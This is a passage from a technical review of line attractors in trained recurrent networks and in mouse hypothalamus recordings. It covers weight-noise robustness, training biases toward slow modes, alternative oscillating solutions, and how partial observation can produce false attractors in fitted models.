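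The 500 or so points in the Yelp LSTM could therefore belong to a line with a slow leak or to one with a few stable points along it. The time constants show that these two cases differ only modestly over one review. A more direct test would start the network at each slow point, run it without input for 175 steps, and record how much the readout changes. This would measure only the drift that affects the answer and would need no cutoff.

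### Adding noise to the weights

Sussillo and Barak tested fragility a decade before Ságodi and colleagues' paper. They added random noise, with a standard deviation η between 10⁻⁷ and 0.1, to the recurrent weights of their trained moving-average network, which stores two values on a sheet of slow points. For each noise level, they made 50 altered networks and tested each on 1,000 examples.

The original network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. With a noise level of η = 0.006, the mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average. In square-root terms, the typical error rose from about 0.0003 to at most 0.1, for inputs between −1 and 1. The main problem was that the output drifted. When the researchers repeated their search on a network with this much noise, they found the sheet in roughly the same place, with a higher q at all its slow points. They also found a new fixed point away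 from the sheet.

A rough calculation suggests why the network still worked. If V is the change in the weights, an eigenvalue shifts by about ℓ · Vr, where ℓ and r are its left and right eigenvectors, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1. This ignores the flattening of the units' response curves. If ℓ and r are the same unit vector, the shift is typically about η, which is 0.006 here, and the mode has a time constant of about 170 seconds. The pulses arrived 5 to 30 seconds apart, so a stored value would change by roughly 3 to 20% between pulses. When ℓ and r point in different directions, ℓ has to be longer to keep ℓ · r at 1, so the same noise shifts the eigenvalue more.

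Ságodi and colleagues use the persistence theorem to explain why the sheet survives. The explanation fits, but the theorem covers only "sufficiently small" changes and doesn't specify how small, so no one could have used it to predict that the sheet would survive noise of 0.006. The theorem also doesn't rule out the new fixed point, because it describes only the sheet and its immediate surroundings.

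### The claim that continuous attractors are everywhere

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* that continuous attractors may be ubiquitous in neural networks, including image classifiers. Their theorem about recurrent networks is stronger than their experiments on networks without recurrence.

The theorem concerns the Jacobian of the state's velocity in a network with n units. The Jacobian's rank is the number of independent directions in its output. If the rank is at most r everywhere, and exactly r at some fixed point, the fixed points around that one form a surface with n − r dimensions. In the two-unit network from the first section, the change per step has the Jacobian W − I = [[0, 0.5], [0, −0.5]], which has rank 1, so the fixed points form a line.

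As Tian and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the surface attracts nearby states. It also doesn't cover some continuous attractors. Suppose a state in the plane moves toward the circle of radius 1 at a fixed angle, with dr/dt = r(1 − r), where r is now its distance from the centre. The circle is an exact ring attractor, but the Jacobian has rank 2 at most states off the circle, so the theorem doesn't apply.

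Tian and colleagues agree with the fragility argument for trained networks. They write that practical networks typically have one fixed point or a finite number of them, because of random starting weights and imperfect training.

Tian and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of fruit, and measured how the output scores respond to small changes in the image. They described this response with a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The values were very unequal. In one case the largest was about 30, the next 8.6 and the smallest 1.8. The differences grew during training and were smaller for random noise than for real images. They take this as a sign that the samples converge to low-dimensional attractors.

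Unequal singular values in such a classifier aren't evidence for a line attractor, because the classifier processes each image once and has no repeatedly updated state that could return to a line or drift along it. Even in a recurrent network, unequal singular values wouldn't imply memory. The matrix [[0, 10], [0, 0]] has singular values of 10 and 0, but both its eigenvalues are 0, and applying it twice sets any state to zero. Tian and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous derivation from eigenvalues to singular values. Their measurements show only that classifiers are more sensitive to some changes in an image than to others.

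### When the name is fair

A trained network can fairly be called a line attractor if, over the length of its task, displacements off the line mostly fade and the position along the line hardly drifts. The name therefore applies only to durations between the time constant of the slowest mode off the line and the time when the drift becomes large enough to change the network's answers.

In the altered networks of two mutually inhibiting units, these limits are about 0.5 and 333 units of time, so the range is wide. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, they are about 100 and 1,000 tokens if we take the slowest time constant as the upper limit. An average review of 175 tokens falls within this range, but near its lower end:

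| Length of text | Left in the slowest mode | Left in the next two modes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 98% | 82% |
| 175 tokens | 84% | 17% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% | practically nothing |

For a 20-token review, the network has three directions that hold information, so calling it a line leaves out two of them. If the slowest mode decays at this rate throughout a 5,000-token text, the network is a leaky integrator that has lost the information from the beginning. It is accurate to call the network "an approximate line attractor over reviews of about 175 words." Anyone who uses the term "line attractor" should report the length of the task, the slowest time constant off the line, and how far the readout drifts during the task when no evidence arrives.

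## Why training finds line attractors, and when it does not

Approximate line attractors appear in vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, both in networks that read reviews and in networks that add up noisy signals. Calling them universal could mean that networks trained on the same task end up with the same dynamical structure, or that any network that can do the task must have that structure. Agreement between trained networks doesn't prove that the task requires a line, because researchers usually train all their networks by much the same method, and the line could come from the method.

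### The same task in thousands of networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested how much trained networks have in common. They used the same four architectures as in the sentiment study, each with two response curves (tanh and ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units, and four strengths of L2 regularization. For each of these 96 configurations, they searched for good training settings and then trained 30 networks from different random starting weights, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, the sine generator and context-dependent integration. The last is similar to the task Mante and colleagues trained their network on, but the output is the running sum of the relevant stream of noise over 30 steps.

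The researchers first compared the networks' activity by finding the linear transformation that best aligned the states of two networks given the same inputs. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and response curve in all three tasks. But the measure was a poor indicator of mechanism. On the integration task, an untrained network could match a trained one better than two trained networks with different response curves matched each other.

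They then compared the fixed points by drawing a graph for each flip-flop network. The nodes are the fixed points, and the arrows give the probability that a state starting near one point moves to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The comparison only works for networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% that had an unusual number. This makes the networks look slightly more alike than they are, since an unusual number of fixed points is a clear sign of a different arrangement.

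In networks trained on context-dependent integration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors with every architecture and both response curves. The arrangement of the fixed points along the line differed between response curves but not much between architectures. These differences probably matter little over 30 steps, since small changes to a network's weights can rearrange the fixed points on a slow line while barely changing the network's behaviour.

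The number of slow modes is a more important difference. The vanilla networks integrated their input with a single mode whose eigenvalue was 1, whereas the gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1. To see how many modes each network needed, the researchers removed the linearized network's modes one by one, starting with the fastest-decaying, and measured how well the remaining modes integrated a single input. The vanilla networks needed only one mode, while the gated networks needed several.

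A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.97 keeps 40% of its initial amplitude over a 30-step trial. If a gated network has many such modes, a displacement off the line partly persists until the end of the trial, so "line attractor" describes the vanilla networks better than the gated ones.

### What the task demands

Adding up a signal places an exact condition on a network. If the output at step T has to equal the sum of all inputs so far, then a small increase in an earlier input x(t) must increase the output by the same amount. By the chain rule, this means

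w · J_rec(T) ⋯ J_rec(t+2) J_rec(t+1) J_inp(t) = 1

where w is the readout. The Jacobians here describe the steps the network actually takes, so they need not belong to fixed points.

The task therefore determines the product of the Jacobians but not the individual Jacobians. A line attractor gives the required product because every Jacobian along it has a slow mode that carries the input forward, but other sequences of Jacobians can give the same product.

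For example, 100 units can be connected in a chain. At each step, the first unit receives the input, each later unit copies the value of the unit before it, and the readout adds up all 100 units. An input of 3 moves one unit along the chain at each step and contributes 3 to the output for 100 steps before it leaves the chain. The chain is a perfect integrator for any trial of up to 100 steps. Yet all its eigenvalues are zero and its only fixed point is the state where every unit is zero, so an analyst looking for slow points would conclude that it has no memory.

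A linear network needs an eigenvalue of 1 to store a running sum of its inputs only if the sum has to last for more steps than the network has units. After k steps, an input's effect is the total of terms cλ^k, one per mode. With N modes, this total can equal 1 for N steps in a row without an eigenvalue of 1, but not for N + 1 steps. The trials in the universality study lasted 30 steps, and its smallest networks had 64 units, so even a linear network of that size could have added up one input stream without any slow mode.

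A line needs fewer weights than a chain. The 100-unit chain has 99 recurrent weights and 100 readout weights, all equal to 1. A single unit that keeps its own value needs one of each. A training method biased toward small weights should therefore be more likely to find the line.

### Small weights and slow modes

In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) worked out this preference for a simpler task. A continuous-time linear network receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Without recurrent input, a unit's activity decays with a time constant of 1. The readout vector c has a fixed length of 1, and the cost is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights.

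The cheapest solution has the recurrent matrix W = α c cᵀ, which slows a single mode and leaves all the others to decay at their natural rate. The stored value shrinks by a factor of e^(−(1−α)τ) during the delay, so the input weights have to be larger by the inverse of this factor. The total cost is

α² + e^(2(1−α)τ)

where the first term comes from the recurrent weights and the second from the input weights. For a delay of 5:

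| α | Time constant of the slow mode | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 149 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 3.5 |
| close to 1 | very long | about 2 |

For any delay of 1 or more, the loss keeps falling until α reaches 1, where the mode is marginally stable. For a delay of 0.5, the best α is about 0.69, which makes the network a leaky integrator. Keeping the weights small therefore favours a line attractor only if the network has to remember for long enough.

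An explicit penalty on the weights may not be necessary. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under some simplifying assumptions, gradient descent finds a similar solution without one if the weights start small.

The result changes if the quantity being minimized is the network's total activity. A persistent mode produces a lot of activity because it stays active through the whole delay and long afterwards. The networks with the least total activity resemble a chain that amplifies the signal as it travels, so most of the activity occurs around the moment of readout. With N units, total activity can't fall below τ/N, and a well-designed chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit.

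The saving in activity makes the network more sensitive to noise. Let E_x be the total activity that a pulse of size 1 causes, and E_q the variance that steady noise in the units causes in the output, relative to the strength of the noise. Then

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

For a delay of 10, a network with an activity cost of 1 must have a noise sensitivity of at least 100.

They found a similar trade-off in nonlinear networks that had to remember one of two values. When training mainly penalized large weights, the networks stored the values in separate stable points. When it penalized high activity strongly enough, the stable points disappeared, and the networks used precisely timed bursts of activity instead. The same task and architecture produced different mechanisms depending on what training minimized.

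A network that reads reviews can't time its activity in this way, because a review can end after any word. The recall task has a fixed readout time, which makes timed solutions much easier, so the result doesn't show that a sentiment network trained for low activity would work without a line attractor.

### How many dimensions learning changes

Line attractors are also consistent with how gradient descent changes the weights. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained networks of 256 units on a two-bit flip-flop, a context-dependent decision and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. They wrote the final weights as W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the random starting matrix and ΔW is the change made by training.

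Training placed no constraint on ΔW, but ΔW was still close to a low-rank matrix. To measure how much of it the network used, the researchers kept W₀ and replaced ΔW with its best approximation of rank 1, 2 and so on, until the error fell below 5% of its initial value. This took a rank between 2 and 10 on all three tasks, out of a possible 256.

They explained the effect with a linear network that has to turn a constant input into a target output. If the recurrent weights start at zero, their first change is proportional to w mᵀ, where m contains the input weights and w the readout weights. This rank-1 matrix turns the activity pattern that the input causes into the pattern that the readout detects, which is the most direct way to correct the output.

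A rank-1 matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. If a network's recurrent weights start near zero, a rank-1 change can therefore slow only one mode, and the rest keep decaying quickly. Low-rank learning helps explain why trained networks have few slow modes, but not why those modes are slow. In the linear example, the eigenvalues stay at zero during the first phase of learning and grow only later.

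The random starting weights, W₀, still matter. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ but left the small learned change, ΔW, as it was, performance dropped sharply unless W₀ was very weak. Training had evidently adapted ΔW to the particular W₀ it started from.

The full weight matrix of a trained network also looks far from low-rank. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained 100-unit networks on context-dependent integration without regularization. In one network, they had to keep 88 of the weight matrix's 100 principal components to keep the error within four times the original.

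They then ranked directions instead by how much removing each one from the weight matrix changes the network's next state, measured at states the network visits during the task. The top 15 directions were enough for the task. Most of the weight matrix is therefore irrelevant to the task, and it makes the small relevant part hard to find.

Gates make slow modes easier to form. In an update-gate network, each unit follows

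h_i(t+1) = g_i h_i(t) + (1 − g_i) c_i(t)

where c_i is a newly computed value and the gate g_i lies between 0 and 1. If g_i is 0.99, the unit keeps 99% of its old value at each step without any help from the recurrent weights. This fits the many eigenvalues near 1 in the gated networks. It can't be the reason for the line itself, since vanilla networks have a cleaner one on the integration task. Gates may matter more for long texts, because the vanilla network trained on Yelp oscillated instead of forming a line.

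Some researchers, including Turner and Barak (2023) in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, say that trained networks have a simplicity bias. The networks tend to use a few simple structures, such as fixed points and cycles, and to reuse them where they can. *KPFlow* (Hazelden and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dynamic collapse" for different networks reaching effectively the same solution, which can happen even when training starts from a highly chaotic network. Neither term explains why this happens, but two possible explanations are the preference for small weights and the low rank of the weight changes.

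### Networks trained to avoid the usual solution

If a task requires a line attractor, training should never produce a network that does the task without one. William Qian and Cengiz Pehlevan tested this in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* by pushing networks toward other solutions during training. They trained vanilla networks of 128 units on context-dependent integration, in trials of 100 steps with the running sum as the target output. As a baseline, they trained 40 networks normally, ten at each of four strengths of the random starting weights, from 0.01 to 1.5. All 40 had two lines of slow points, one for each context.

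They then took one normally trained network as a reference and trained a new network with an additional penalty:

total loss = task error + 0.05 × S

S measures how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's activity. If the rows of X contain the new network's firing rates and those of Y the reference network's, S is approximately

1 − min |XM − Y|² / |Y|²

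where the minimum is over all matrices M. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the new network's activity is of no use. Before computing S, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that affects its output. Two networks that give the same answers must share this part, so penalizing it would work against the task. They trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

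Predicting the reference from the new network, rather than the reverse, can detect the usual solution even when only a few units carry it. A network could keep a copy of that solution in a few of its units and fill the others with strong, irrelevant activity. Several common similarity measures would then fall close to zero, although the network still used the usual mechanism. The copy would still allow a perfect prediction of the reference.

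The penalized networks learned to integrate, but their activity oscillated. Their fixed points were unstable, with growing oscillatory modes, and the networks did not use them directly to hold the sum. Only the reference network had marginally stable modes at its fixed points. In normal networks, a linear classifier could decode the context (which stream mattered) from the activity, but the first penalized network required a nonlinear classifier.

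A network can store a number even while its state keeps moving. Suppose two units rotate their joint state by 30 degrees around the origin at each step. The state's distance from the origin stays the same, so it can store a number, although the origin is the only fixed point. The number can be recovered at any time from the sum of the two squared activities. But to add to it, an input has to push the state outwards, and that direction changes at every step. On a straight line, the same push always works, which may be one reason why training finds the line more easily. This example is only an illustration, since the study did not establish exactly how its oscillating networks store the sum.

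The researchers used the same procedure on the three-bit flip-flop and on the task of remembering an angle:

| Task | Normal networks | Penalized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | Two lines of slow points | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
| Three-bit flip-flop | Eight stable points with saddles between them | No stable points at the eight output states |
| Remembering an angle | A ring of slow points | Rotating activity, with unstable fixed points in place of the ring |

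The penalized networks made small but visible errors in their flip-flop outputs. In the angle task, the direction in state space that encodes the angle rotated along with the activity, while the trajectories for different angles stayed in order.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* tested whether these networks merely imitated the usual solution by comparing them with normal networks under conditions outside the training range. Under familiar conditions, the normal networks usually performed better. On integration, the second penalized network did moderately better than the normal ones when the input was very noisy, and it coped with longer trials. It also did moderately better on the flip-flop under strong noise. On the angle task, the first penalized network was clearly better when a long delay coincided with strong noise, but clearly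 worse when the delay was short. The second never outperformed the normal networks on this task and seems to have learned it less well.

These gains are weak evidence that oscillating solutions are more robust. Each comparison is between one or two penalized networks and 40 normal ones, and different penalized networks did better on different tasks. Determining whether the oscillations or chance produced the gains would require many penalized networks per task.

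The penalized integrators work without a line of slow points, so integration does not require one. They also show that ordinary training finds only a narrow range of the possible solutions, as Pagan and colleagues showed for the selection of evidence by replacing input weights.

### When ordinary training finds something else

Training can also find other mechanisms without a special penalty. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks trained to compare two signals separated in time. The networks stored the first signal's value in the amplitude of an oscillation that gradually faded. This resembles the rotating example, except that the amplitude only has to last until the second signal arrives.

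Networks trained with identical settings can find qualitatively different solutions to the same task, even when their outputs match during training. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) showed this on several tasks in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports several internal structures for the same task and loss function in networks that generate rhythms, and recommends checking any mechanism across independent training runs.

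It is less clear what controls this variety. Qian and Pehlevan cite work showing that changing ordinary training settings is sometimes enough to produce distinct solutions, including *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and colleagues, 2025). Qian and Pehlevan also note that solutions to timing tasks already vary somewhat, and suggest testing whether more demanding tasks allow less variety.

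*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training settings can matter in a timing task. A network with recurrent weights of rank 2 starts from a given state and must output 0 during a delay, then 1. Some networks solved this with a line of slow points, along which the state drifted until it was time to respond. Others used a limit cycle, in which the state moved around a loop and reached, at the right time, the part that produces a response.

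The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, helped determine the mechanism. For a given delay, low learning rates tended to produce slow points, and higher ones tended to produce limit cycles. In one network, a line of slow points formed first, then bent, and finally became a limit cycle, so the mechanism researchers found depended on when they stopped training.

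Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the role of the learning rate with a one-dimensional system:

dx/dt = x² + r

For a small positive r, the state slows down near x = 0, where there is a ghost of a fixed point. The state takes time T = π/√r to pass it, so training can lengthen the delay by making r smaller. But a small change δ in r alters the delay by about T³δ/(2π²), so doubling the delay makes it eight times as sensitive to changes in r. Large training steps therefore overshoot. In one analysis, the highest usable learning rate falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay reduces it by a factor of 16 to 32.

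The design of the task also affected what the networks learned. When the researchers extended the training period to include the 30 milliseconds after the response, most networks learned limit cycles. Longer delays also favoured limit cycles, considerably more so with the extended period.

These results apply only indirectly to line attractors, because the network has to measure time rather than store a number. Its state is supposed to move along the slow points, and in a network keeping a running total, that movement would introduce errors. The results still show that the presence of slow points can depend on training details that many readers would consider unimportant.

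### A network whose fixed point moves

In the networks described so far, the state is the only memory. The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a separate memory. It processes an image for a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks, and selects which parts of the image to attend to at each tick. For each of thousands of pairs of units, its memory stores a running average of the product of the two units' activities. The network computes its answer from these averages instead of directly from the state.

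*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analysed one such network, which had 4,096 units, ran for 50 ticks and was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. At each tick, Hannagan froze the memory, the image features and the recent history, then repeated the state update to find where the state stopped changing. The state reached a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. Thousands of runs from other starting states never reached a different fixed point.

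These fixed points attract the state strongly. The largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.15, so even the slowest mode typically decays by 85% per tick. There is no line of slow points at any tick. The fixed point moves because the memory changes, and the state follows one tick behind. On average, the state was 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

Each tick apparently has only one fixed point. Over successive ticks these points form a curve, which could look like a line attractor in a plot of the states, but a state placed anywhere on the curve other than the current fixed point would leave the curve almost immediately.

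The attraction comes mainly from the architecture. An untrained machine already had it, with a median eigenvalue of 0.05. When Hannagan combined an untrained recurrent part with the trained image-processing part, the median was 0.24, so training strengthened the attraction only moderately.

This network can do without slow modes in its state because it has a separate memory of thousands of running averages, which the designers built in. Training can adjust how fast each average decays, and in this network the decay is negligible over 50 ticks. Freezing the averages before looking for fixed points leaves this memory out of the analysis.

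The network needs this memory. When Hannagan froze the state after 10 ticks and let the memory keep averaging the same activity, final accuracy fell from 73% to 2–3%. But the memory doesn't seem to collect evidence the way a sentiment network does. The whole image is available from the first tick, and in a test with 50 classes, a linear classifier could already identify the class from the state at that tick with 79% accuracy. Hannagan attributes most of the network's growing certainty to the increasing size of its output scores. The analysis covers only image classification, with one large network and two small ones, so it doesn't show what happens on a task that requires counting.

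### Task, architecture or training method

The task determines what information the network has to keep. Networks trained with similar methods form a line for two exclusive classes, a triangle for three and a ring for a direction, so the training method alone can't easily explain the shape. Where the network can keep the information, and how many slow modes hold it, depend on the architecture.

Neither of them requires the state to stand still. The penalized networks had the same architecture and task as the 40 normal ones, and they kept a running sum in activity that kept changing. Networks therefore use slow points mainly because training favours small weights and simple dynamics. An explicit weight penalty isn't essential, since the networks Krause and colleagues trained without one also had slow points.

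The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for the laboratory tasks, where researchers have varied the training objective. None of these studies penalized a sentiment network for having a line attractor. Such a network probably has fewer alternatives, because it must be able to produce an answer after any word, and a chain would need to be as long as the longest review. Still, the oscillating vanilla network suggests that moving activity is possible in sentiment networks too.

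## Line attractors inferred from brain recordings, and false ones

Anyone who analyses a task-trained network starts with its update function F, but nobody has the update function of a brain circuit. To look for a line attractor in a brain, researchers record some of its neurons, fit a model to the recorded activity, and search the model for slow modes and slow points. They then attribute what they find to the circuit. This last step adds four assumptions:

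- Neurons outside the recording don't produce the slow signals.
- The researchers know the circuit's inputs or can approximate them. A slowly rising input makes activity rise slowly even in a circuit without memory.
- The model is able to express the circuit's real mechanism. A model with five dimensions can't contain a chain of a hundred steps.
- A model that reproduces the recorded activity also has the right dynamics in states that the circuit rarely visited, such as those off the line.

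The linear fits to the monkey recordings have already shown that two different models can fit the same data equally well.

### An aggressive state in the mouse

Stimulating certain neurons in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus, makes a male mouse attack, but few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked instead for a signal in the whole population. They reanalysed calcium imaging from encounters between resident mice and intruders. This method uses a fluorescent protein to track each neuron's activity.

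Their model, a recurrent switching linear dynamical system, divides the activity into a few regimes. Each regime k has its own linear update:

x(t) = A_k x(t−1) + V_k u(t) + b_k

Here x is a state with seven or eight dimensions, and another matrix reconstructs the neurons' activity from it. The input u contains the distance between the animals and the angle at which the resident faces the intruder. Nair and colleagues used the fewest regimes and dimensions that captured 90% of the variance.

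In the regime with the most attacks, one dimension had a much longer time constant than the others. The abstract gives it as over 50 seconds and the results section as over 100. At 15 frames per second, the imaging rate for some of the mice, time constants of 50 and 100 seconds correspond to nearly identical eigenvalues, about 0.9987 and 0.9993. Episodes of this regime lasted only about 80 seconds on average, so a typical one is too short to show such a slow decay in full.

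On a scale from 0 to 1, the position along the slow dimension averaged 0.30 when the mice were sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. It stayed high between attacks and fell over tens of seconds after the intruder left. When a second intruder arrived 30 to 60 seconds later, the state jumped away from the line of slow points and soon returned to nearly the same place on it.

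Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). Nair and colleagues suggest that the circuit's dynamics may underlie differences in aggressiveness. But attacking more could also lengthen the fitted time constant, because a mouse that attacks for most of an encounter produces long stretches of high neural activity.

To measure how line-like each model was, they defined a line attractor score,

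log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. The results section treats any score above zero as a sign of a line attractor, but the score can't be negative, since τ₁ is the longer of the two by definition. The methods section sets a more meaningful threshold of 1, which requires the slowest mode to last at least twice as long as the next. The LSTM trained on Yelp, with time constants of about 1,000 and 100 tokens, would score about 3.3.

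The method doesn't find a line in every recording. In the MPOA, another part of the hypothalamus, the scores were close to zero and the activity rotated during mating. In the VMHvl, the researchers also found a line for male mating, which involved mostly different neurons. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) reported one in the female VMHvl in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons' activity directly.

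### Stimulating chosen neurons

Microscopes that can aim light at single neurons require the mouse's head to be fixed, so it can't fight. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) therefore had mice watch other mice fight in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Separate recordings from freely moving mice had shown that about 70% of the neurons contributing to the slow dimension were the same in watching and fighting. The models fitted to the head-fixed mice again had a slow dimension, x₁, and a faster one, x₂, which responded when an intruder appeared.

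After removing the fighting mice, Vinograd and colleagues stimulated five neurons at a time for two seconds, waited 20 seconds and repeated the pulse. If the VMHvl has a line attractor, each pulse to the neurons that contribute most to x₁ should move the state further along the line. After a pulse to the x₂ neurons, the state should leave the line and then return.

Both predictions held. In eight mice, activity along x₁ rose with successive pulses and didn't fall back to its starting level between them. In seven mice, activity along x₂ jumped with each pulse and then faded. When the researchers moved the state with x₁ pulses and then stimulated x₂ neurons, the state returned to where the x₁ pulses had left it. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither group had no effect on either dimension.

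They also stimulated single neurons to see which others responded. In about 36% of the pairs of x₁ neurons, the effect was stronger than any effect of an x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron. Mice with stronger connections among their x₁ neurons had longer fitted time constants (r² = 0.87 after the third pulse and 0.59 after the first, in eight mice).

The word "causal" in the title refers to the neural dynamics. The stimulation didn't visibly change how the mice behaved, so the experiment doesn't show that moving the neural state along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

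### How a chain comes to look like a line

The main objection to inferring attractors from recordings concerns unrecorded neurons. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits of 500 neurons, both of which could add up an input signal. One was an approximate line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain like the one in the previous section, but with patterns of activity in place of single units. Every pattern also drove the last pattern in the chain directly, which kept the activity low-dimensional.

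They then fitted a five-dimensional linear model to 25 neurons from each circuit and gave the fitting procedure the exact input signal. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. Both also had a single slow mode, even though the chain itself has none. Their line attractor scores were above 6, which means that the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next.

Two neurons are enough to show where the false mode comes from. Neuron A drives neuron B, neither excites itself, and each receives its own noise:

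da/dt = −a + noise
db/dt = −b + a + noise

Suppose we record only B and fit the model

db/dt = −b + w b + noise

The true value of w, B's excitation of itself, is 0. But the model has no term for a, and b tends to be high when a is high, so the fit uses b as a substitute. With enough data, least squares gives

w = cov(a, b) / var(b)

For noise of unit strength, the covariance is 1/4 and the variance of b is 3/4, so w = 1/3. The fitted time constant is 1/(1 − w) = 1.5, but a push to B actually decays with a time constant of 1. If we record both neurons, the fit correctly gives a weight of 1 from A to B and no self-excitation.

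The error grows with the number of hidden neurons. The table applies Qian and colleagues' formula for a simple chain to the case where only the last neuron is visible. In every chain, the true self-excitation is 0 and the true time constant is 1.

| Neurons in the chain | Fitted self-excitation | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
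| 100 | 0.91 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 25.2 |

The slow activity in the 500-neuron chain is real. The last neuron's activity stays correlated with itself for about 20 units of time because noise from far up the chain is still arriving. The fitted model has no chain to delay those signals, so it can produce slow activity only with a slow mode. Qian and colleagues prove that as the chain gets longer, with a fixed number of neurons visible at its end, one fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0. In their continuous-time notation, this is the pattern of an ideal line attractor.

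A strong connection can have the same effect as a long chain. If A drives B with weight g, the fitted self-excitation is g²/(g² + 2). For g = 10 this is 0.98, which gives a time constant of 51. But B's activity stays correlated with itself for only about 2 units of time, so running the fitted model and comparing its fluctuations with the recording would reveal the mistake. That check would hardly help with the 500-neuron chain, where the two times are much closer, at 20 and 25.

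Qian and colleagues found similar errors in circuits with low-rank weights. When they observed 5% of the neurons, a rank-2 circuit without slow modes looked like a line attractor, and a rank-3 circuit looked like a plane attractor.

The method detects a real line attractor if the circuit's weights are symmetric. In such a circuit the modes don't drive one another, and Qian and colleagues prove that the slowest fitted mode then can't last longer than the slowest real one. It may decay faster, so the line can look leakier than it is. This guarantee is of limited use for brain recordings because nobody knows in advance whether the brain circuit's weights are symmetric.

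Qian and colleagues tried several other fitting procedures on nonlinear circuits, and all of them produced the wrong attractors, often limit cycles that the circuit lacked. Adding 200 hidden neurons to the fitted network didn't remove the errors either. Even recording every neuron isn't enough if the analyst picks the smallest model that explains most of the variance. For the two 500-neuron circuits, that rule would select at most two dimensions, too few to represent a long chain. Nair and colleagues used a similar rule to choose the size of their models.

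### What the stimulation rules out

In the two-neuron example, pushing B directly would settle the question, because the push would fade with a time constant of 1. In the 500-neuron chain, a push to the last neuron would also fade with a time constant of 1, whereas the fitted model predicts 25. Vinograd and colleagues did the equivalent experiment on neurons they had recorded, and the activity lasted. This is good evidence that the x₁ neurons don't merely pass on slow signals from elsewhere in the brain. The sight of a fight can't explain the persistence either, because the fighting mice were gone by then.

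The experiment doesn't exclude a chain within the VMHvl. A signal started near the beginning of a chain lasts until it reaches the end. In the chain that Qian and colleagues simulated, each stage is a pattern spread over all 500 neurons, so stimulating any five neurons would start signals at many stages at once. The sum of these signals could then fade slowly, and further pulses could add to it. Qian and colleagues mention the stimulation experiments, which appeared after they had finished their own work, and say it is not yet known how precisely such stimulation must be targeted to distinguish a line from a chain.

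One could check whether the same neurons stay active during the 20 seconds after a pulse. On a straight line attractor, the pattern of activity along the line keeps its shape, whereas in a chain it changes as the signal moves from stage to stage. The projection onto x₁ combines many neurons into one number, so it could stay high in both cases.

Slow synapses could also explain part of the result. Vinograd and colleagues could match the measured density of connections in their simulated circuit only if each connection's effect lasted around 20 seconds, as it might with neuropeptides. With connections that slow, five stimulated neurons could keep others active for tens of seconds without receiving any signal back.

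The way the pulses added up is also ambiguous. The total stopped growing after the third pulse, which the researchers attribute to the limited length of the line. A leak could produce the same result. If each pulse adds 1 and the total decays exponentially, this much is left 20 seconds after each pulse:

| Time constant | First pulse | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
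| 100 seconds | 0.82 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 2.43 |

With a time constant of 20 seconds, the total levels off at the third pulse. With 100 seconds, it would still grow by about a fifth at the fourth pulse, unless it had reached the end of the line attractor. The fitted time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds and their correlation with connection strength suggest that mutual excitation contributes. But the stimulation is clearer evidence that the VMHvl can add up pulses and hold the result for tens of seconds than of how it does so.

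### Fitting methods tested on known dynamics

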